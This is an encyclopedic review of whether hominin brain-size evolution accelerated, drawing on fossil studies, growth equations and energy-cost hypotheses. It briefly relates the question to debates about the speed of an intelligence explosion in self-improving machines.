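# Does human brain evolution show accelerating returns to intelligence?

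## What would it mean for intelligence to have accelerating returns?

Human brain evolution is the change in the size and organisation of the brain along the human lineage since it split from the one leading to chimpanzees and bonobos. The textbook chapter *Paleoanthropology* dates the split to roughly 6.5 to 9.3 million years ago and calls everything on the human side a hominin. Over the last three million years or so, hominin brains roughly tripled in volume. Stone tools appeared and grew more elaborate. The population grew from about 10,000 two million years ago to about 4 million when farming began some 10,000 years ago, according to figures the economist Robin Hanson uses in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

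Writers have drawn opposite lessons from these facts. Barras (2024), in New Scientist, describes brain expansion as an evolutionary accident that set off changes which then made the growth spiral. Hanson treats population growth as fairly steady, with the population doubling about every 250,000 years. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated", and points to symbolic language and cumulative innovation. Some people have joined the debate because they treat human evolution as evidence about how fast machine intelligence could improve itself.

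### The record in outline

Most of the fossil evidence consists of measurements of cranial capacity, the volume inside the braincase. The values below are typical, but individuals vary widely.

| Group | When it lived | Typical cranial capacity (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | about 400 |
| *Sahelanthropus* | about 7 million years ago | about 360 |
| *Australopithecus* | about 4.2 to 2 million years ago | about 450 |
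| *Homo erectus* | about 1.9 million to 110,000 years ago | about 950 (range roughly 550 to 1,250) |
| Neanderthals | about 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | about 1,450 |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago to today | about 1,350 |

Larger brains evolved late in hominin history. The textbook chapter *How Did the Hominins Evolve?* dates upright walking to 7 million years ago, stone tools to 3.3 million and larger, more complex brains to 2.8 million. Hominins therefore walked upright for some four million years with brains about the size of a chimpanzee's. Neanderthals had slightly larger brains than people have now, but they also had heavier bodies. For that reason anthropologists often prefer relative brain size, which compares a brain with the size expected for the body, and they call an increase in it encephalization. Barras reports that brains have recently shrunk by about 10 per cent.

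### Four relations behind one phrase

A return is the output a process gains from each added unit of input. The phrase "returns to intelligence" does not specify the input or the output, and people have used it to mean at least four different pairs.

One pair has selection pressure, added up over generations, as its input and thinking ability as its output. Selection pressure is how strongly differences in a trait affect the number of surviving offspring. Returns diminish if each further gain in thinking ability takes more selection than the last. Nobody can measure the input directly, so the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses evolutionary time as a "proxy measure" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). This works only to the extent that the pressure stayed constant. If the pressure doubled and brains then grew twice as fast, the return on selection would not change, but a graph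 of brain size against time would bend upward.

Another pair to compare is brain size and thinking ability. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of around 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ among living people, which leaves most of the variation in IQ to other causes. Comparisons across species are harder to interpret. Humans have roughly four times the cortical volume of chimpanzees and, in Yudkowsky's judgement, get more than four times the real-world benefit from their intelligence. But the two brains also differ in organisation, and Yudkowsky warns that the obvious conclusion about scaling would be wrong. Returns to brain size may also have a limit. In a note in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the mathematician I. J. Good wondered whether a brain beyond a certain number of neurons would meet "insuperable problems of organisation", as an overgrown firm does. Gains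 in thinking from more selection, more brain tissue or better brain organisation all count as cognitive returns.

Fitness returns, by contrast, are the gain in surviving offspring from better thinking. They have to make up for the large amount of energy that neural tissue uses. An adult brain uses around 20 watts, about a fifth of the resting body's energy use. Fitness is also relative. If a slightly cleverer hominin outwits its neighbours and leaves more children, selection favours cleverness strongly, but once everyone's descendants are equally clever, the group may be no larger than before.

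Population and economic growth therefore need their own heading. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), Hanson credits enlarged brains and the innovations they embodied with a huge expansion of the human niche, the range of environments people can live in and resources they can live on. Population is the usual measure of this expansion. Hanson explains in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) that for most of history, new productive abilities mainly increased the number of people living near subsistence and hardly made people richer.

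One of these relations can show accelerating returns while another shows diminishing returns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three successive additions of 300 cubic centimetres to the brain raise thinking ability by 10 points, then 7, then 5. Cognitive returns to brain size are diminishing. But if the last 5 points take a group past the level at which children learn more from their elders than each generation forgets, knowledge accumulates, and the population can start to grow faster than it ever did, even though the last gain was the smallest. Conversely, each addition to the brain might improve thinking more than the one before, while the need for food and the difficulty of births rise faster still, so that brains stop growing. Someone looking only at skulls would see brain size level off and wrongly infer that bigger brains no longer improved thinking.

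Human population growth since farming began is a real example. The population has gone from about 4 million to more than 8 billion with no increase in brain size, so larger individual brains can't be what sped up growth. Yudkowsky makes the same point about technology, all of whose known progress came from brains of essentially constant design.

### Growth curves and one equation

"Accelerating" is also a loose term. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays fixed. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The three processes below all start at 100 and initially grow by 10 per cent per period.

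| Periods elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 4 | 140 | 149 | 167 |
| 6 | 160 | 182 | 250 |
| 8 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 272 | no finite value |

The linear process takes 10 periods to double and another 20 to double again. The exponential process takes 6.9 periods for each doubling. The process in the last column takes 5 periods for the first doubling, 2.5 for the second and 1.25 for the third.

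A single equation generates all three:

dx/dt = c·x^b

In the equation dx/dt = c·x^b, x is the size of whatever is growing, dx/dt is how fast it grows, c is a positive constant that sets the overall pace, and b sets how strongly growth depends on current size. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, c·x^(b−1). Whether returns accelerate depends on whether this rate rises or falls as x grows.

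- With b below 1, the percentage rate falls and doublings take longer and longer. At b = 0 growth is linear. Between 0 and 1 each period still adds more than the one before, which many people would call acceleration.
- With b equal to 1, the percentage rate is constant and growth is exponential.
- With b above 1, the percentage rate climbs with size, and x reaches infinity at a finite date. The last column of the table has b = 2.

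No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying by the date when it predicts infinity. Hanson recalls an early attempt to fit such a curve to world population, which soon became notorious for predicting infinitely many people in the early twenty-first century.

Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article describes two opposing forces on growth in any economic era. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more innovations, which speeds it up. An exponent b above 1 means that the second force is stronger. There is no reason to expect the same force to be stronger for brain tissue as for economies, or for the hunting era as for the industrial one.

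Telling the curves apart takes good data, especially over a range as small as a tripling. Suppose brains grew from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres. Halfway through the period, linear growth would put them at 900, exponential growth at about 780, and growth with b = 2 at 675. The gap between the last two is about 100 cubic centimetres, much less than the spread within *Homo erectus* alone.

### Reinvestment

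Reinvestment, in which a process's output raises its own rate of improvement, could push b upward. Yudkowsky illustrates this in a blog exchange with Hanson, collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, the graph of distance against time is a straight line. If the wheelbarrow's speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the graph is an exponential curve, and b in the equation has gone from 0 to 1.

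The inventor Ray Kurzweil reaches the same result for computing in the appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He assumes that computing speed is proportional to the world's knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, so b = 1. Yudkowsky's 2013 report adds another feedback loop. It starts with human researchers who double the speed of computers every 18 months, then supposes that the researchers themselves run on those computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, so computing speed reaches infinity after 36 months, which is the b = 2 pattern. Yudkowsky presents this as a deliberately naive extrapolation and intends only the direction of the change to be taken seriously.

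Reinvestment does not guarantee accelerating returns. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to k further units in the next round. If k is 0.5, a gain of 10 brings 5 more, then 2.5, and the total never passes 20. If k is above 1, each round's gain is larger than the last. Yudkowsky borrows the symbol from nuclear physics, where k is the number of neutrons that each neutron produces, and uses it to distinguish three possible futures for self-improving machines: a "fizzle" below 1, a "combustion" slightly above 1 and an "explosion" far above 1.

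Hominins could not edit their own neurons, so if greater intelligence led to further gains in intelligence, it did so through natural selection. Larger brains produced better tools, richer food and craftier rivals, any of which could have strengthened selection for even larger brains. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky contrasted human science with a machine able to rewrite itself. Scientists build on earlier discoveries while the brain doing the work runs "untouched in the background", but he argued that such a machine would have no fixed part.

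### Where the argument came from

In 1962, Good noted that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good concluded that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would follow at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. Once educated, that last machine could design its own successor. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) used the term "intelligence explosion" for what happens when machines that surpass every human at intellectual work take over the design of machines. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, proposed a general law that any evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the methods from one stage to create the next. On this view, the emergence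 of humans is one step in a sequence that runs from the first cells to computers. The essay describes "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This is faster than ordinary exponential growth, but it never reaches infinity.

In work from 1998 to 2000, Hanson instead described history as a few long eras of steady exponential growth separated by rare, abrupt jumps. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in late 2008. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky cited the hominin line against the view that each step in intelligence is exponentially harder than the last. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky returned to that argument and considered it alongside chess programs, computer chips, scientific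 papers and world output, which have all grown along different curves. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law of returns covers them, and that anyone with a view on the intelligence explosion should write down a causal model specific enough for the historical record to contradict it.

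## Did hominin brain growth speed up?

Hominin brains gained more cubic centimetres per million years late in the record than they did early on. Growth at a constant percentage rate would also produce that pattern, so researchers have tested whether the percentage rate itself rose. Some find that it did, particularly in later species. Others, using much the same skulls, find steady growth or long periods of little change interrupted by rapid increases.

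### Measuring brains, bodies and dates

The older way to measure cranial capacity is to make a cast of the inside of the braincase, rebuild any missing parts and measure how much water the cast displaces. Most researchers now take the volume from a CT scan, which often needs some reconstruction too. The two methods usually agree, but Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, cite a skull from Ngawi in Java that measured 870 cubic centimetres by water displacement and 959 by scan, a difference of 10 per cent. They think the condition of the skull usually matters more than the method.

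The early fossil record is also very sparse. Tattersall and colleagues list one measurable skull for *Sahelanthropus* and four for *Australopithecus afarensis*, compared with 25 for Neanderthals and 29 for *Homo sapiens* before farming.

Body mass is harder to estimate. Researchers use equations to calculate it from the size of bones, preferably the leg and pelvic bones that carried the body's weight. Those bones are rarely found with a skull, so most estimates of relative brain size combine one individual's brain size with body mass estimated from other individuals.

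Fossil dates are also uncertain. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, puts the typical standard error at 5 to 8 per cent of a fossil's age. A skull thought to be 1.5 million years old could easily be 100,000 years older or younger.

### The average rate

If average brain size grew from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over 2.9 million years, it tripled. That is about 1.6 doublings, or one every 1.8 million years on average. The equivalent continuous growth rate is about 38 per cent per million years. At that rate, with 25-year generations, an average brain size of 1,000 cubic centimetres would increase by about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation.

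Real skulls give nearly the same figure. Gingerich merged 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils from the broad lineage leading to modern humans, and found that brain size grew by about 42 per cent per million years. Grouping the fossils into steps of 100,000 years lowered the estimate to 38 per cent.

If brain volume grew at a constant rate of 38 per cent per million years, it would increase by about 210 cubic centimetres in the first million years and about 430 in the last. An upward bend on a graph of brain volume is therefore not evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. If the exponent b in the growth equation were 2, the percentage growth rate would triple, from about 23 per cent per million years at the start to about 69 per cent at the end.

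### Steady growth or steps?

Lee and Wolpoff (2003), in *The pattern of evolution in Pleistocene human brain size*, tested whether a single process could explain the whole increase in brain size within *Homo*, using 94 skulls from between 1.8 million and 50,000 years ago. The brain sizes curve upward over time when plotted in cubic centimetres, but look straight on a logarithmic plot, where a straight line means constant percentage growth.

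Lee and Wolpoff then grouped the skulls by date into 17 groups, picked one skull at random from each of two neighbouring groups and calculated the rate of change between them. They did this 500 times for each of the 16 intervals, which gave 8,000 rates. The rates formed a single cluster with a positive average. If brains had alternated between periods of no growth and rapid growth, the rates should have formed two or more clusters, one of them near zero. Lee and Wolpoff also split the series in two at twelve different dates. Each time, the average rate after the split fell within the middle half of the rates before it.

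This test could miss quite a large acceleration. The skulls dated to 50,000 years ago range from 1,260 to 1,740 cubic centimetres, so rates between randomly chosen skulls vary enormously, and many are negative. The middle half of such a spread is a wide target. Averaging the skulls in Lee and Wolpoff's list gives a different impression:

| Age of skulls (years ago) | Number of skulls | Average cranial capacity (cubic centimetres) | Growth rate since previous row (per million years) |
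|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 1.6 million | 6 | 722 | |
| 1.5 million to 900,000 | 13 | 902 | 38% |
| 700,000 to 600,000 | 10 | 1,052 | 33% |
| 400,000 to 250,000 | 22 | 1,134 | 20% |
| 200,000 to 150,000 | 16 | 1,307 | 145% |
| 100,000 to 50,000 | 27 | 1,461 | 109% |

The averages grow by about 31 per cent per million years from the first group to the fourth, then about four times as fast, by about 127 per cent per million years, from the fourth to the last. However, these averages mix species and regions, and the last two groups include many Neanderthals, who had heavy bodies. Two-thirds of the skulls come from the last 300,000 years, so a few new finds could shift the earlier averages.

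*Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin and colleagues, 2018) compared six models of brain size across all hominins between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago. The models included a standstill, random drift, steady growth, and combinations in which a standstill was followed by another pattern. Steady growth fitted best by a wide margin. The analysis used the logarithm of brain size, so "steady" means a constant average percentage rate.

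They also found that between 64 and 88 per cent of the growth happened within lineages, depending on how many species they recognised. The rest came from large-brained species appearing and small-brained ones dying out.

However, none of the six models had a growth rate that rose over time, so the analysis did not test for acceleration. The sample also ends 500,000 years ago, before the period when the averages in the table rise fastest.

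Other researchers see steps. Shultz, Nelson and Dunbar (2012), in *Hominin cognitive evolution*, identified jumps at about 1.8 million, 1 million and 100,000 years ago, with gradual growth inside *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* as well. Gingerich found four phases instead:

- little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago
- growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago
- little change from 1.5 million to 700,000 years ago
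- growth from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago.

The two accounts do not match. The jump that Shultz and colleagues place at 1 million years ago falls in the middle of Gingerich's second standstill.

Gingerich's phases also depend on the length of the time steps. With steps of 50,000 years, the two growth phases no longer differ from random change. With steps of 200,000 years, the growth phases stand out, but the standstills no longer differ from random change. Gingerich prefers steps of 100,000 years because they roughly match the precision of the dates. Even then, the phases overlap, and their boundaries are uncertain by several hundred thousand years.

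Palaeontologists have known about this difficulty for decades. In 1981 Godfrey and Jacobs published what they called a cautionary tale about gradual, "autocatalytic" (self-accelerating) and stepwise models of brain growth. Du and colleagues cite them among researchers who hold that fossils cannot distinguish gradual from stepwise growth.

Acceleration would also be hard to detect in one of Gingerich's tests. He compared eight studies that covered about 3.2 million years on average with six that covered only the last 1.9 million. If growth had sped up, the shorter studies should show higher average rates, but he found no significant difference. Even growth with b = 2, though, would raise their average rate by only about a fifth, which is easy to miss in samples this small.

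### Brain size relative to the body

The case for acceleration is stronger for relative brain size. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) predicted each hominin's brain size from its body mass and its place in the primate family tree, then measured how far the real brain size exceeded the prediction. The excess was 57 per cent for *Australopithecus africanus*, 121 per cent for *Homo erectus* and 238 per cent for *Homo sapiens*.

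Miller and colleagues then fitted four models to these excesses and compared them by AICc, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Random drift scored −14.6, directional growth −17.6, and directional growth with acceleration −23.4. The gap of nearly six points between the two directional models is fairly strong support for acceleration.

That score is based on little data, though. Miller and colleagues list nine hominin species, each represented by a single average. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* have by far the largest excesses and are close relatives, so much of the apparent acceleration comes from the end of one branch.

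Correcting for body size also changes the shape of the curve. In the figures Miller and colleagues use, the brain grew by a factor of 2.1 from *Australopithecus africanus* to *Homo erectus*, and by 1.5 from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. But female body mass rose from 30 to 57 kilograms in the first step and stayed at 57 in the second. Relative to the size predicted from body mass, the brain therefore grew by a factor of only 1.4 in the first step, but still by 1.5 in the second.

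Recent work on body size makes this correction more important. In 2026, Gardner, Püschel and colleagues analysed body masses from 386 fossils of 21 hominin species. Neuroscience News' *Why Human Body Size Leaped 2 Million Years Ago* (2026) reports that they found slow growth among early hominins, then a jump between 2.5 and 2 million years ago, from about 40 kilograms in *Australopithecus* to 60 or more in *Homo erectus*. Some of the early growth in brain size therefore accompanied growth in body size, so more of the growth in relative brain size came later.

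Researchers are also revising how they correct brain size for body size. They have usually assumed that the logarithm of brain size plotted against the logarithm of body size makes a straight line. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, compared 4,679 animal species and found that the line curves almost everywhere, with brain size rising less steeply in larger animals. A straight line can therefore predict the wrong brain size for a given body size, which distorts the estimate of relative brain size. Hominins cover a narrow range of body sizes, so the effect on their trend may be small.

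### Growth within species

The largest analysis so far, *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024), uses individual skulls instead of species averages. Its dataset has 285 cranial capacities and 431 body masses covering about seven million years. Many skulls have uncertain dates, and some have disputed species names, so the team built 1,000 versions of the dataset. In each version they drew every skull's age at random from its possible range, gave each disputed skull one of its proposed names, and filled in missing body masses.

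They also ran the analysis with 1,000 possible hominin family trees, because closely related species resemble each other and so are not fully independent evidence. They accepted an effect as significant only if it passed the usual 5 per cent threshold in at least 95 per cent of the runs.

Püschel and colleagues split each skull's age into the average age of its species and how much older or younger the skull is than that average. This separates two ways brains could have grown. Later species might have had larger brains than earlier ones, or brains might have grown within each species over time. They split body mass in the same way.

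Püschel and colleagues found that brain size rose significantly over time within species, but they found no significant time trend between species after allowing for body mass and ancestry. Species with larger bodies had larger brains, but the researchers found no link between body mass and brain size within a species. They interpret this to mean that brains grew within each species and that the next species started from the level already reached, with a correspondingly larger body.

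Growth was also faster in later species. It was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. The correlation between a species' growth rate and how recently it lived was 0.74, or 0.9 without Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues plot growth rates for only the eight species with more than ten specimens, and with so few species, one outlier can change the result a lot.

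They tested for acceleration by comparing different descriptions of these growth rates. Their Model 1 gives every species its own rate and has no rule about which should be higher. Model 4 drops the separate rates and adds an interaction term, which ties the growth rate of a species to its average age. The part of Model 4 that deals with time looks like this:

log(brain size) = … + β₁·S + β₂·W + β₃·S·W

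Here S is the average age of the species and W is how far the skull's age is from that average. The growth rate within a species is β₂ + β₃·S. If β₃ were zero, brains would have grown at the same rate in every species. Püschel and colleagues found that the rate was higher in more recent species and describe the overall pattern as gradual but accelerating.

Model 4 nevertheless fits worse than Model 1. It scores −888 on the deviance information criterion, another measure that balances fit against complexity, while Model 1 scores −939 (lower is better). This large gap means that species' growth rates differed in ways that their dates do not explain.

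Model 4 probably also overstates how certain the acceleration is. Because it has no separate rate for each species, it treats every skull as independent evidence about whether brains grew faster in later species. But 20 Neanderthal skulls all come from one species, so they are mainly evidence of how fast Neanderthal brains grew. A stricter test would include both the interaction term and separate rates for each species, which none of the four main models does. Püschel and colleagues present the four models as complementary and do not choose a single best one.

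Body mass is another weak point. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no body mass of their own, so Püschel and colleagues gave each of these a mass drawn at random from the range for its species. In well-sampled species, they also took account of the skull's age and region. Randomly assigned masses cannot show whether heavier individuals had larger brains, so the method partly explains why the study found no link between body mass and brain size within species. The finding is plausible anyway, because the link is weak in living people and other primates. But the method would also make it hard to detect whether bodies had grown along with brains within a late species.

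Püschel and colleagues ran many checks on their results. They merged disputed species, left out *Sahelanthropus*, removed body masses estimated from skulls and filled in missing masses by a different method. The results did not change substantially.

### Do short spans make growth look faster?

Measured rates of evolution tend to be higher over short periods, and later species had shorter histories. *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.8 million years and Neanderthals about 360,000. If brain size fluctuates, the ups and downs largely cancel over a million years, but over 100,000 years a single upswing can account for most of the measured change.

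Gingerich measured this effect by comparing all 4,747 pairs of dates in the series. The typical rate of change fell as the time between the dates grew, in proportion to that time raised to the power −0.71. By that rule, rates measured over a span one-fifth as long, such as the Neanderthals' compared with that of *Homo erectus*, would be about three times as high even if brain growth had not sped up.

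Gingerich's rule is also relevant to the averages from Lee and Wolpoff's list, in which brains grew four times as fast over the final 200,000 years as over the preceding 1.4 million. The final span is about a seventh as long, and the rule predicts rates about four times as high from that difference alone. The close match is partly luck, because the rule describes differences between samples at single dates and the table uses broader averages. Still, a late burst of this size is not surprising in an irregular series.

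Du and colleagues found other signs of irregular growth. They used the strength of natural selection in living populations to calculate that steady selection should enlarge brains by about 20 per cent every 300,000 years. Growth within hominin lineages fell short of this in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. They concluded that selection for larger brains came in episodes too short for the fossil record to show, with standstills or random drift in between.

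Dating errors add to the problem. *Australopithecus afarensis* lived from about 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago. At that age, an error of 5 to 8 per cent is roughly 170,000 to 280,000 years, a large part of the species' history. Errors of that size put skulls in the wrong order and make any real trend look flatter. For a skull 100,000 years old, the same percentage is only 5,000 to 8,000 years. Brain growth could therefore appear slower in early species simply because their dates are off by more years.

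These effects probably do not explain the whole pattern. Short spans exaggerate decreases as much as increases, so chance should have made brains in some late species appear to shrink quickly. Püschel and colleagues found brain growth within every species they analysed, and it was fastest in the latest ones. A fairer comparison would measure each species over the same length of time and with similar dating errors, but they do not describe such a check. Until someone does this, the size of the acceleration remains very uncertain, and some of it may not be real.

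### Small brains late in the record

Some late hominins had small brains. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago and had a cranial capacity of roughly 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. *Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. Its one measured skull held about 430 cubic centimetres, little more than a chimpanzee's. Some Neanderthals of the time had brains four times as large. Tattersall and colleagues doubt that either species belongs in *Homo*.

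Brains have shrunk in other primates too. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, a comparative study of the primate family tree, found decreases in absolute brain size on about 14 per cent of its branches, and body size also decreased on every one of those branches. *Homo floresiensis* would fit that pattern if its ancestors were larger.

The importance of these two species depends on what the trend is meant to describe. Gingerich leaves them out because the series follows the lineage leading to modern humans. That is reasonable, but choosing a lineage partly because it ended with large brains makes growth look more inevitable than it was. Püschel and colleagues include both species and report that their results do not depend on them.

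There is also evidence that the growth was not a fluke in a single lineage. Tattersall and colleagues argue that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. They think the growth in each was episodic and irregular, and that it looks like a smooth curve mainly because researchers assign too many fossils to too few species.

### The end of the rise

Brains stopped growing before farming began, and they may have shrunk since. Tattersall and colleagues give an average brain volume of 1,499 cubic centimetres for 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the last ice age, and 1,330 for people today. Gingerich's series also ends with a slight decrease. Other researchers estimate a loss of 100 to 150 cubic centimetres over the last 10,000 years.

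DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size*, tried to date the change using nearly 1,000 skulls of fossil apes, hominins and modern people. With a change-point analysis, which searches for the dates at which a trend changes direction or speed, they found turning points about 2.1 million, 1.5 million and 3,000 years ago, the last being the start of a decrease in brain size. Adding *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* made the two early turning points less clear but left the recent one in place, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Human brains decreased in size 3,000 years ago*.

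Villmoare and Grabowski disputed the decrease in 2022. Their main objection, as summarised by the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, was that more than half of the 987 skulls, which spanned 9.8 million years, came from the last 100. So few came from the preceding millennia that the analysis could place a turning point near the present with little evidence of what happened around then. When Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed parts of the dataset, they detected no decrease over the period. DeSilva and colleagues replied that the decrease was real and encouraged more work on its timing and causes.

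The dispute also affects the case for acceleration, because Püschel and colleagues, whose fossils stop at the end of the last ice age, count *Homo sapiens* among the species whose brains grew fastest. If brain size has not changed since *Homo sapiens* appeared, as Villmoare and Grabowski suggest is possible, the trend towards faster growth would lose one of its few late examples.

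## What made brains grow, and did growth feed on itself?

Selection enlarges brains only if people with larger brains leave more surviving children despite the large amount of energy the extra tissue needs. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, uses estimates of 313 megajoules a year to maintain a kilogram of brain and 30 for a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. At those rates, an *Australopithecus* with a 450-gram brain and a 30-kilogram body used about 14 per cent of its maintenance energy on the brain. A woman with a 1.3-kilogram brain and a 50-kilogram body uses about 22 per cent.

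The brain uses a larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at about age five, when the body grows slowly, the brain uses energy equal to two-thirds of the body's resting needs. Large heads also make births harder, and large brains take years to mature.

### When a bigger brain pays

Chu (2024), in *Human brain evolution in a Malthusian economy*, turns this trade-off into an economic model. Families inherit different brain sizes and live by hunting and gathering on a fixed area of land. The number of children per adult is

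children = (γ/ρ)·(y − κ)

Here y is the food each adult obtains, κ is the food an adult needs to survive, ρ is the cost of raising a child, and γ is how much parents value children relative to their own consumption. A larger brain raises both y and κ, so larger-brained families spread only while their extra food exceeds their extra needs. Population growth reduces this advantage because, with less land per person, the same increase in brain size brings in less extra food.

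In Chu's main example, needs rise with the square of brain size, while productivity rises linearly with slope θ, the amount each unit of brain adds to hunting and gathering. This produces a best brain size, which grows with θ. With Chu's benchmark values for needs, θ must roughly quadruple for the best size to rise from 620 cubic centimetres, typical of *Homo habilis*, to 1,400. Chu suggests that stone tools and fire raised θ, since they help only a species clever enough to use them.

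Growth does not feed on itself in Chu's model, because larger brains have no effect on θ. The acceleration comes from the assumption that θ rose about 15 times as fast after 2.5 million years ago as before. After that, θ rises steadily and brain growth slows. The formula gives about 1,150 cubic centimetres by 1.25 million years ago, but skulls of that age in Lee and Wolpoff's list average only about 900. The model explains why brains might grow when they become more useful, but it offers no evidence that their usefulness rose at an increasing rate.

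### How hominins could afford it

One proposal is that hominins fuelled larger brains by saving energy elsewhere in the body. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler pointed out in 1995 that the human gut is much smaller than expected for a primate of human size, and that the energy this saves roughly matches the extra energy the brain uses. If this trade-off were general among mammals, those with large brains should tend to have small guts. In 2011, Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler looked for that pattern in 100 mammal species and did not find it after correcting for body fat. Smaller guts may still have freed energy for hominin brains, but this is hard to test directly because guts do not fossilise.

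A richer diet could have made both a small gut and a large brain possible. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara found in *Why big brains?* (2021) that primate brain size is consistently associated with ecological factors, particularly diet. Hominins were butchering animals before their brains grew much. However, Andrew Barr and colleagues reported in 2022 that evidence of meat-eating does not increase steadily after *Homo erectus* appears, once they accounted for researchers having collected more material from some periods than others. Meat may have helped start brain growth, but there is little evidence that eating more and more of it sustained that growth.

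Cooking makes food softer and easier to digest. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that a primate with a human-sized brain and body would have to eat for more than nine hours a day if it lived on raw food as other primates do. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025), González-Forero and Gómez-Robles date the establishment of fire control to the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago, when average brain size was already approaching 1,000 cubic centimetres. Richard Wrangham has argued that cooking began much earlier, with *Homo erectus*, but traces of fire from that time are rare and disputed. Cooking is therefore a better explanation for the later growth in brain size than for the earlier growth.

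Finally, hominins may simply have used more energy. Herman Pontzer and colleagues found in 2016 that, adjusted for body size, people burn about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos. At González-Forero's maintenance rate, the roughly 850 grams of brain added since *Australopithecus* use about 175 kilocalories a day, so the surplus could cover them. But we cannot tell from measurements of living apes when the surplus appeared, and it also supports more frequent births.

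All four proposals explain how hominins could afford larger brains. None explains why they spent the energy on brains instead of on more children.

### Does the growth require a feedback loop?

Many researchers think brain growth fed on itself. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, argue that two million years of growth in an organ that uses so much energy "almost inevitably implies a positive feedback loop". *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, a study of how people reason about others and learn from them, also treats the speed and size of the changes, and their demands on the body, as reasons to look for a runaway process. It names social competition and cumulative culture as the two main candidates.

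The speed of brain growth is the weakest of these reasons. Du and colleagues calculated that steady selection, at the strength seen in living populations, could have enlarged brains faster than hominin brains actually grew in almost every period. It is harder to explain why the growth persisted, since something had to keep the benefits of a larger brain greater than its growing drawbacks. A feedback loop could have done that, but so could a series of outside changes, such as new habitats that repeatedly made foraging harder.

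### Rivals and mates

According to the social-competition theory, growth in intelligence feeds on itself because people compete to outwit their neighbours. Each generation is cleverer on average than the last, so the old tricks stop working and getting ahead takes still more cleverness. Another version applies the same reasoning to groups, where cleverness helps members cooperate against rival groups.

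This loop can go on indefinitely without speeding up. Suppose the cleverest tenth of each generation always has twice as many children as everyone else. The reward for being ahead is then the same whether the average brain is 500 or 1,000 cubic centimetres. If inherited differences also stay the same in percentage terms, brains grow at a constant percentage rate. That rate would rise only if the reward got bigger or the inherited differences got wider.

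Comparisons between living primates give some support to social competition, but more to foraging. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* used population density as a rough measure of social difficulty and daily travel distance as a measure of foraging difficulty. Travel distance was clearly associated with the size of the whole brain and of both prefrontal regions. The association with density was much weaker for the whole brain and not significant for one of the regions. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles warn that large brains may be the cause in such correlations rather than the effect, since species that evolved them for another reason may then be able to live in larger groups or harsher places.

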